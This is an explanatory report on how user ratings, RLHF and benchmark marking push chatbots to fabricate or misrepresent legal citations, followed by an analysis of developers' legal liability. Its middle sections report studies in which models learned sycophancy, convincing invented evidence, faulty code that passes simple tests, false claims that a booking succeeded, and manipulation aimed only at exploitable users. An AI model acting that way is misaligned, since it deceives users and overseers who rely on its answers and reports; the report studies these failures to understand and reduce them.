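If a reward model learned from these ratings to score each answer as the logarithm of its ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs, the preference formula would give the fabricated case a 94% chance of being preferred to the honest admission. If all 20 exposed users had come back to complain, the chance would still be 69%. It would take 46 such complaints to make the two answers equally likely to be preferred, which is more than the number of fabricated cases that reached a court. If the 20 users paid fines of $1,000 each, their $20,000 would appear in the training data as a single thumbs-down.

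The result depends heavily on users disliking the admission. If they rated it like the other answers, it would beat the fabricated case 60% of the time. There is some evidence that users do dislike such answers. Han and colleagues found that their model of Love reactions sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of the training data, with little success. The human raters described earlier showed a similar preference when they marked down hedged answers.

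### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one occasion when user ratings probably helped to make ChatGPT worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

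OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account three days later added that the update contained several changes, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test isolating the effect of the ratings.

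User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI gives no figures on whether the updated model made more false statements, so the episode is evidence about agreeableness rather than fabricated cases. But the two problems can occur together when someone has a weak legal claim, because the most agreeable answer is that the law is on their side. OpenAI also disclosed that at the time it used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block releases. It promised to treat hallucination as a reason to block future releases, but did not say what error rate would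 be too high.

### Experiments on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found related problems in models that are now old and small. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward stands in for human judgement. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. People had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In another, people had ten minutes to judge a computer program.

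| Task | What earned a reward in training | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answers like those that users of a public chatbot site preferred | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Answers like those that evaluators of this task had judged correct | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

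The models' own accuracy barely changed, but people got worse at spotting the errors, even though they spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones. The reading model had already invented evidence before the training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After the training, the invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its statistics, which the model had made up. A fabricated precedent persuades a reader in much the same way.

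Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem comes from rewarding answers that hurried people believe, not from reinforcement learning alone. But the evaluators had only a few minutes, and a judge's clerk with a legal database would catch many more errors.

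Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model using only simulated user ratings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated user tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted the error. Over several rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A chatbot that falsely claims to have found a precedent can likewise get a better rating than one that admits it found none, if the user rates the answer before looking up the case.

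In another setting, a simulated therapy chat, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved normally with everyone else. The legal equivalent would be a chatbot that gives fabricated cases to lay people, who can't check them, and careful answers to lawyers. Nobody appears to have tested this. The experiment is also an extreme case, because the ratings came from other language models and real developers combine ratings with many other signals.

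Han and colleagues have better evidence, from users' reactions to a real product. They trained three versions of Meta AI's model with different weights on predicted Love reactions and tested each on at least a million prompts. The version with the highest weight received 28% more Love reactions than the version with none, but its average helpfulness score fell by 16%, from 1.53 to 1.28. It also ended conversations too early, because people often react to a friendly goodbye with a heart. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%.

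The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and covers more than accuracy, so its fall does not show how many more false statements users received. But Han and colleagues noticed that the program predicting Love reactions was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### How developers use ratings now

Meta became more cautious with ratings after a failure of its own. A reward model trained on user conversations rated replies from the twelfth version of its chat characters better than those from the previous version 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. In the A/B test, however, users engaged slightly less deeply with the new version than with the old one. Nie and colleagues concluded that the training had exploited flaws in the reward model. They now aim to keep that rate below 65%, and they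 consider predictions of user reactions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They use predicted thumbs-ups only to choose among replies that the chatbot has already written.

If a developer gives ratings less influence over training, a mistaken thumbs-up does less to reward an invented precedent, but a thumbs-down that correctly reports a fabricated case also has less effect.

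A complaint may do more good as a test question. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that OpenAI tested the model on prompts from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Its individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. The improvement is smaller for whole answers because, as with the ten-citation briefs earlier, a single false claim is enough to make an answer contain an error. For example, if an answer makes ten independent claims, cutting the error rate per claim by a third, from 10% to 6.7%, reduces the chance of at least one error by less than a quarter, from 65% to 50%.

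OpenAI used flagged conversations again for GPT-5.5 Instant, which it began to give all ChatGPT users on 5 May 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on those conversations than GPT-5.3 Instant, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on prompts about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. OpenAI measured these reductions itself, and the percentages don't show how many false claims remain. The high-stakes figure also combines law with other fields, so the improvement in case citations could be much smaller.

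These tests still depend on users noticing the error. If nobody questions a fabricated case, the conversation will not be flagged unless the developer finds the mistake by other means.

### Expert graders and automatic checks

Developers can reply that they don't leave accuracy to users. OpenAI lists correctness among its reward signals, and Meta's main signal came from trained annotators. Fabricated cases also seem easy to catch automatically. Within seconds of the chatbot writing a citation, a program can check a legal database to see whether the case exists. It can do this for all 1,000 answers in the example above, not just the few that users rate. If the database holds full texts, the program can check quotations too.

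Such checks are weaker on misrepresented cases, which pass the lookup because they are real. Training could make this problem worse. The programming models in Wen and colleagues' experiment earned rewards by passing two simple tests. They learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people came up with, while their accuracy hardly improved. A chatbot rewarded for every citation found in the database might similarly learn to cite famous, real cases that have little to do with the question. The developer would see fewer fabricated cases, but the remaining errors would be harder for a lay person to find.

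A lawyer can judge whether a decision supports the argument and whether courts still follow it, but this takes time. Wen and colleagues consider expert judgement without a time limit too expensive for large-scale training. Han and colleagues' data on Love reactions contains a million examples. If a lawyer needed half an hour per answer, grading that many would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of full-time work. Developers can manage with far fewer expert judgements, but they must choose which areas of law to cover. A grader who has only three minutes may be as easy to convince as the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

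Experts also disagree with one another, particularly on unsettled points of law. To measure how much this matters, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. When they tested a reward model against one randomly chosen annotator, training appeared to make no difference: accuracy was 59.0% before and after. On the pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. They suggest that tasks that demand factual precision may need stricter agreement than their own. In law, that could mean paying three lawyers to read the same decision.

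Replacing the lawyers with another language model would be cheaper but less reliable. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This reduced the bad behaviour in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

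## What benchmarks reward and what a lower score costs a developer

Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark could expose invented cases that user ratings miss, because it does not depend on users noticing the mistake. Whether it exposes them depends on the questions and the marking rule.

### How marking turns answers into a score

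On most benchmarks, a program or another language model compares each answer with the correct one. A match earns one point and anything else earns nothing. The score, usually called accuracy, is the share of questions that earned a point.

Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 requests for a citation, and both can answer 60 of them without guessing. On the other 40, one chatbot guesses and is right 30% of the time, while the other responds "I don't know."

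| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72% |
| Chatbot that admits doubt | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |

The guessing chatbot ranks higher, although anyone who copied its citations into court papers would file 28 false ones.

Kalai and colleagues prove that "I don't know" is never the best reply under this kind of marking. It always earns zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and therefore an expected score above zero. The proof assumes that a right answer exists. If no court has ever decided the point, the right answer is "there is no such case," but a benchmark can award a point for it only if its designers include such questions.

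In June 2025 they checked ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards (public tables that rank models) for this marking. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses real user chats, which a language model scores from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer containing an invented case, though this is inferred from the instructions, not from actual scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, but it lists eight of the same ten benchmarks, so it adds little independent evidence.

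Developers use the same all-or-nothing marking in training. Researchers at MIT write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model only for being right. They warn that this training can make models give more false answers in other subjects, because a wrong guess is penalized no more than an admission of doubt.

Some tests do reward caution. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, includes questions about social bias to which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, is scored for calibration as well as accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly would still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0% confidence each time. They also doubt that extra hallucination tests will change much while caution lowers a model's score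 on the main benchmarks.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

Their proposal is to change the main benchmarks. Each question would come with a confidence threshold *t*, and the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model that has a probability *p* of being right:

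expected score of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gets the best score by answering when *p* is above the threshold and admitting doubt when it is below. The table applies this rule to a citation in which the model has 30% confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score of giving the citation |
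|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 |

With a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the guessing chatbot in the earlier example would fall from 72 points to −12, while the other would keep its 60. (These scores use the 3-point deduction that the paper's formula gives for this threshold, although the paper prints 2.)

The idea comes from exams for people. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine have deducted points for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold stated in the question because otherwise a developer has to guess how cautious its model should be. With the threshold stated, a single model can do well at every level of caution, and testers can raise the threshold to check whether the model's error rate falls.

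Choosing the threshold is harder because the deduction for a wrong answer should ideally match the harm it causes, and that harm differs from user to user. Suppose a good citation is worth $100 to a self-represented litigant and a false one brings a $1,000 fine. She should use a citation without checking it only if its chance of being right is above 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 91%. A lawyer who looks up every case, and loses only a few minutes on a false one, could accept a much lower threshold.

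The rule also can't help a model that doesn't know when it is unsure. A chatbot that is 90% confident in an invented case will still cite it when the threshold is 75%. It will lose points, and its developer may then try to correct the overconfidence, but the proposal includes no experiment showing how well this works. Web search doesn't remove the need for better marking either, because a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing.

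### Exam questions and litigants' questions

Another weakness of legal benchmarks is that lawyers prepare the questions, as Andrew Lou and David Shin of Yale Law School discuss in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. LegalBench, one of the best-known benchmarks, covers skills such as spotting the legal issue and applying a rule. LEXam uses questions from law school exams. In both, someone has already put the facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the case has reached. The bar exams that aspiring lawyers take supply the facts in much the same way.

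In one LEXam question, a Dr. Genius appraises a property in the Swiss canton of Lucerne at Katrina's request, and the model has to say which statements about their contract are wrong. If Katrina asked a chatbot for help, she might write three paragraphs about how rude he was, leave out what they agreed about payment, and assume that a contract has to be in writing. She would need the chatbot to notice that the payment terms were missing and ask about them.

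Lou and Shin tried a simple version of this with 100 LEXam questions and three small OpenAI models. They added a typing error to every second, third or fourth word, or surrounded the question with sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. The models are old, and few people make a typing error in every second word, so the experiment doesn't show how well a current chatbot would perform.

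Facts that users leave out probably matter more than their spelling. The two cite one study in which models silently filled in such facts 41.1% of the time. In another, extra training in reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at declining to answer. If the same happens with legal questions, a developer could raise its chatbot's score on law exams while making it more likely to invent something for a confused litigant. Nobody has yet tested this across several areas of law.

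### Real citations that do not support the answer

A benchmark that checks only whether a cited source exists will miss errors that can be just as harmful. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real, covers civil appeals and sets a 30-day deadline, but the next paragraph allows 60 days if a federal agency is a party.

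A user who asks on day 40 would give up an appeal they could still bring. Making the opposite mistake and telling someone with a private opponent that they have 60 days could make them miss the deadline. Both answers would pass a check that the source exists and is on topic.

Taranukhin and Shwartz call what is missing "legal warrant". A source warrants a claim if it exists, supports what the answer says, applies to the user's court and facts, is still in force, and has as much authority as the answer claims. A dissenting opinion, for example, is real but isn't binding. They propose scoring each important claim separately and giving more weight to claims about deadlines, eligibility, custody or the loss of a home. An answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law would get zero for how it handled the question, however good the rest was.

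The researchers tried the method on six questions with 18 answers, all of which they had written themselves. The test showed that the labels can be applied, but it didn't measure how often real chatbots make such errors. The researchers acknowledge that their case is weaker if the labels rarely change how models rank.

The extra weight matters because an average can hide a small group of serious errors. On a test with 950 questions about legal vocabulary and 50 about deadlines, a chatbot that got all the vocabulary right and 20 of the deadlines wrong would score 98%, but a tenant who asked it about a deadline would have a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer.

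### Tests with no correct case on offer

In most legal benchmarks, the right answer is always among the options. For *Commit or Abstain?*, M. Mikail Demir modified one such benchmark, CaseHOLD, which uses passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick that case's holding (the legal point the court decided) from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 questions, and in 1,670 of them also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer.

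He tested six ordinary language models and four "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When no holding was correct, the ordinary models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the lowest and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the highest. TypeSafe's Jev, the most cautious decision model, did so 30% of the time. But Jev also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that had a correct holding, compared with less than 8% for every ordinary model.

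The next table shows how much the ranking depends on the scoring rule. The last two columns are calculated from Demir's results. The final column deducts 3 points for each wrong holding, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, and deducts nothing for a mistaken "none".

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong holdings per 100 questions | Points per 100 questions, with deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.4% | 19 | 22 |
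| pplx-decider (decision model) | 73.1% | 26 | −4 |
| Jev (decision model) | 63.9% | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.1% | 36 | −46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 56.5% | 42 | −69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.1% | 48 | −95 |

Jev and GPT-6 Luna have nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-6 Luna picked twice as many wrong holdings. Perplexity's pplx-decider scores nine points higher than Jev on accuracy but lower than Jev when the score penalizes wrong holdings. Gemini ranks first on both measures, so a model with more legal knowledge can do well on both without declining to answer as often as Jev does.

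Demir thinks the ordinary models rarely choose "none" because their developers train and grade them on tasks that reward answering. That fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, but the experiment can't confirm the cause. It also didn't include any company's largest model, and the ordinary models ran with little or no reasoning and could reply only with an option's letter. A chatbot that can search and explain itself may do better. Every cited case was real, so the test measures how models misrepresent cases, not whether they invent them.

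### Tests of single claims and of the reasoning behind them

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models can detect when a court decision does not support a claim about it. They had a language model write 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, in the style of lawyers' briefs. A quarter of the claims were true to the decision, half contradicted it, and a quarter added something that wasn't in it. Seven models then received each claim with the full text of the decision.

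Accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. On average, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims but 15.4% of those with an invented addition. Much of the second figure comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted nearly half of the claims with an invented addition but still scored 81% overall. Without it, the average is about 10%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7% of these claims.

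The hardest additions to spot were precedents that the decision never mentioned. On average, the models judged 72% of those claims correctly, compared with 96% of claims that reversed the outcome. Some of the recorded errors are debatable, however. One claim said an appeal was about leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. Demir and Canbaz counted it as unsupported because the decision gave only the number of the statute that makes this a crime, although the claim was legally correct.

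A correct answer can still rest on legal errors. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 systems on Chinese law and examined both their final answers and the steps that led to them. When the final answer was correct, the steps still contained at least one legal error 68% of the time, on average. The errors included invented statutes, overlooked exceptions and wrong deadlines.

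This rate would be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only those multiple-choice and similar questions that six other models had got wrong in all four attempts. A language model did the marking. Chinese courts also rely far less on precedent than American ones. But a litigant has to give a judge reasons and sources, and a benchmark that marks only the final answer can't show whether those are sound.

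### Who sees a lower score

People mostly see benchmark scores on leaderboards and in the documents developers publish with a new model. Google's document for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results on several of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same ones. Stanford's annual AI Index repeated some of these results for a wider audience. A developer whose model admits doubt more often therefore looks worse in the figures that journalists and customers see.

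Results from legal tests tend to come out too late to affect a release. The Princeton results on GPT-5.1's false citations came out in June 2026, after OpenAI had moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI could have run a similar test before releasing GPT-5.1, but it is not public whether it did.

OpenAI has promised to treat hallucination as a reason to block a release, but there seems to be no public example of any developer delaying a model because it invented court cases.

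OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 Instant make fewer false claims, but these reductions are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models declined to answer. A model can make fewer false claims because it is more accurate or because it makes fewer claims overall. Demir wants anyone who evaluates legal AI to publish two error rates as well as accuracy: how often the tool cites something when no authority answers the question, and how often it fails to cite an authority when one does. With both rates, a self-help centre could choose a more cautious tool than a law firm that checks everything would.

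### Whether a lower score costs customers

No available figures show how many customers a developer loses over a poor hallucination score. The loss is probably small among people without lawyers. They are unlikely to read research papers before asking about an eviction, and many use a free version, so the developer loses no subscription if they leave. Law firms can test a product on their own questions before paying for it, so they have more influence.

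A bad test result does not drive away every professional user. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did worst of the three products in the 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tool may have been a different or much improved product, and one user is little evidence about sales.

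Caution can also lose a developer customers. A chatbot as careful as Jev would turn away about a quarter of the people it could have helped, and a rival that always answers would seem more useful until someone checked its answers. A developer might accept losing those customers if false answers cost it more, but in most cases the user pays the fine.

### Whether published scores change what developers do

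There is good reason to think that scores change models. Researchers built Humanity's Last Exam because the leading models had come close to perfect scores on many older benchmarks, which shows that developers make progress on what testers measure. Kalai and colleagues give a smaller example, chatbots that began too many replies with "Certainly". One test for that habit is enough to correct it, because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score. But admitting doubt does, so they want to change the main benchmarks and not just add another one.

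Lou and Shin likewise expect developers to build better tools for self-represented people once a benchmark shows how those people fare. Testing this prediction would not be expensive. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first set of 250 questions, with every important claim checked against its source, would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work. Two lawyers could finish it in three or four weeks, although new models would need further checking.

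The recent spread of decision models shows that companies will also compete on calibration when buyers want it. TypeSafe released Jev, a decision model trained to be well calibrated, in September 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that by October, OpenAI, Perplexity and Liquid AI also offered decision models, and a public index listed more than 170 from many developers. Low prices explain part of the demand, since Jev cost about a twentieth as much per question as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most buyers are programmers who build the models into other software and can measure the errors themselves, which a person asking a chatbot for a precedent usually cannot do.

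## Who can be held liable in law

Suppose the tenant who paid a $500 fine for citing an invented case wants the money back from the chatbot's developer. No court seems to have ordered a developer to repay such a fine in any reported case. She would have to sue under an existing kind of claim, and each requires something she would find hard to prove. She would be in a much better position if a human lawyer had invented the case.

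### What the client of a human lawyer can do

A lawyer who signs a brief that cites an invented case normally pays any fine himself. If his client also suffers a loss, she can sue him for malpractice. She must prove that he was acting for her, that his work fell below the standard of a competent lawyer, and that this caused her loss. The invented case makes the substandard work easy to prove, but causation is harder. If she claims that she lost her case because of the mistake, she normally has to show that she would otherwise have won. The New York homeowner whose lawyer filed 23 fake citations might be unable to show this, because he had defaulted on his loan.

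A client who wins a malpractice claim also needs someone able to pay. Solicitors' firms in England must carry insurance against such claims. Most American states don't require it (Oregon does), but many lawyers buy it anyway. Even a client who gets no money can complain to the licensing authority, which can suspend or disbar the lawyer. Product Law Perspective, a blog by lawyers who defend companies, points out that ChatGPT carries no malpractice insurance and that no bar association can discipline it.

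Lawyers also have little freedom to contract out of this liability. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, forbid a lawyer to limit malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer advises the client on that agreement, but no similar rule applies to chatbot developers.

### Contract and terms of use

To sue for breach of contract, the tenant must identify a promise the developer broke. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers contain no promise that a cited case exists. Under those terms, OpenAI provides the service "as is" and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous twelve months. A tenant using the free version could recover at most $100 of her $500 fine, and a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. The terms require private arbitration for most disputes but allow claims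 in small claims court.

A judge can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term, but few lawyers would argue for that over $500. The terms are more useful to OpenAI as a defence. In the Nippon Life case, OpenAI told the court that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's content as a substitute for professional advice, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*.

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its usage policies to bar users from giving tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" (quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*). Mark McCreary, who co-chairs the AI practice of the law firm Fox Rothschild, told Bayles that he expects the change to protect OpenAI against future litigants (*ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, 2026).

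The policy may protect OpenAI less than expected. It restricts users and did not stop ChatGPT from answering legal questions. A tenant who asks about her own eviction is receiving advice, not giving it, and she needs no licence to represent herself, so it is unclear whether she has broken the policy. Her opponent in court might also treat the policy as an admission that OpenAI knew of the risk. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reads Nippon Life's complaint as arguing that OpenAI saw the risk and responded with a rule for users instead of changing the system.

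The rule was not entirely new either. OpenAI's usage policies of March 2023 prohibited offering tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. From 2024 the company had a similar rule for businesses that build products on its models. This history weakens the argument that OpenAI noticed the danger only in October 2025, but it also shows that the company has known for years that people use its models for legal advice.

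### Negligent misrepresentation

A claim for negligent misrepresentation suits the tenant's facts better, because it can cover purely financial loss from false information. The details vary by state, but she would generally have to prove that:

- the developer supplied false information in the course of its business, to guide people like her in their affairs;
- it failed to take reasonable care over the information;
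- she relied on the information, and was justified in doing so;
- she lost money as a result.

One chatbot user has won such a claim. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline gave no such refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held that it was just part of the airline's website.

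The decision is of limited help to the tenant. Small claims decisions bind no other court, and the facts of her case are different. Air Canada was answering a question about its own fares from a customer buying a ticket, and the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. The developer of a general chatbot did not make the law the chatbot describes, and a litigant does have a duty to check. The judge fined the tenant for failing to do so, which makes it very hard for her to argue that her reliance was justified. The defendant in *Moffatt* was also the company that used the chatbot to serve its customers, and the ruling did not decide whether the company that built the software would have been liable.

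*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) was a defamation case, but the judge dealt with two of the same problems. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl doubted this, found it was false and didn't publish it. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned about errors. It also found no evidence of negligence, since Walters had not shown what a reasonably careful developer would have done differently.

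A user with better evidence might still win. Riehl had not believed the answer, whereas the tenant did and lost money. A plaintiff today could also cite the Princeton test, in which GPT-5.1 gave false citations about five times as often as an OpenAI model from 2024, and ask why the newer model did worse. But a judge who agreed with *Walters* about warnings might never consider that question.

A German court took a different view of warnings in 2026. Google's AI-written search summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Regional Court of Munich rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, as Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports. The court issued a temporary injunction for the publishers,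 whom the summaries had damaged, so the ruling does not establish that a user who believes a false answer can recover her losses.

Someone who never went to court would find it easier to prove reliance. The dismissed worker in the earlier example, who missed her deadline because of a fabricated precedent, had signed no filing and had no duty to a court to check the precedent. She may also have lost far more than $500. She would still have to overcome the warnings and the cap on liability and show that her claim against her employer had been worth something, and she would need to have kept the chat.

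### Product liability

In most American states, the maker of a defective product can be liable to someone the product injures, even if the maker was careful. The injured person must show that the thing is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm.

Three lawsuits in Florida seek to hold OpenAI liable for a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT can't count as a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In May 2025, another federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot service that a 14-year-old had used before his suicide.

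Courts have long separated a product from the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. A developer could argue the same about a false citation. The tenant could reply that Putnam did not write the encyclopedia, whereas OpenAI's own system wrote the citation.

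She could also base her claim on the chatbot's design instead of its words. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes how this distinction worked against Meta and YouTube. A California jury found them liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm regardless of its content. In a case about fabricated citations, the alleged defect would be that the chatbot shows people citations without first looking them up. A plaintiff can name a safer design, since a program can look up citations in seconds.

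But even if the tenant proved a defect, she probably would not recover her $500. Under the economic loss rule, most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, such as a fine. The rule does not block claims for physical harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that inaccurate medical advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If he wins, the ruling could establish that a chatbot is a product, but the tenant would still need an exception to the economic loss rule.

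### Consumer protection

State consumer protection laws are more favorable to people seeking money. A consumer typically has to show that a business did something deceptive or unfair and that she lost money because of it. Some of these laws also let a successful plaintiff recover her lawyer's fees, which can make a small claim worth bringing.

Deception is hard to find here because a chatbot's false statement about a case is not obviously a claim by its developer about the product, and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The tenant would have a stronger claim if an advertisement had promised reliable legal help. According to the National Law Review article, Nippon Life blames OpenAI's marketing of its bar exam results for Dela Torre's trust in ChatGPT. The complaint itself mentions an exam score of 297 but makes no such claim about marketing.

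The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought a case against DoNotPay over its advertising. The company sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer without evidence.

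DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The order is a warning to companies that exaggerate what their legal AI can do. It does not make developers liable for false answers if they advertise modestly and warn of errors. The tenant could not use the same law herself, because private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. These suits, described in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), do not centre on legal advice. But an attorney general could take the same approach on behalf of litigants, combining many losses too small for anyone to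 sue over alone.

### Unauthorised practice of law

Every American state restricts legal work to people with a licence. The Illinois Supreme Court has long defined this work to include preparing court papers and, in general, all advice to clients on legal matters. A chatbot that drafts a motion is doing work covered by this definition. Kalish argues that a friend who did for Dela Torre what ChatGPT allegedly did would plainly have broken the law.

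Software companies have faced such claims before. In *Janson v. LegalZoom*, a federal court in Missouri let a group of customers pursue a claim that the company had practised law by selling documents its software filled in. The judge wrote that using a computer instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction", as Bayles recounts. But LegalZoom's employees also reviewed the documents, whereas ChatGPT usually answers with no person involved.

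The tenant would have to show that the law applies to a developer whose program gives legal advice, and that she can recover money under it. The Illinois statute makes an unlicensed practitioner guilty of contempt of court, which punishes the offender but does not by itself compensate anyone. She would also have to prove that the lack of a licence caused her loss, when licensed lawyers can cite invented cases too, as those in *Mata* did.

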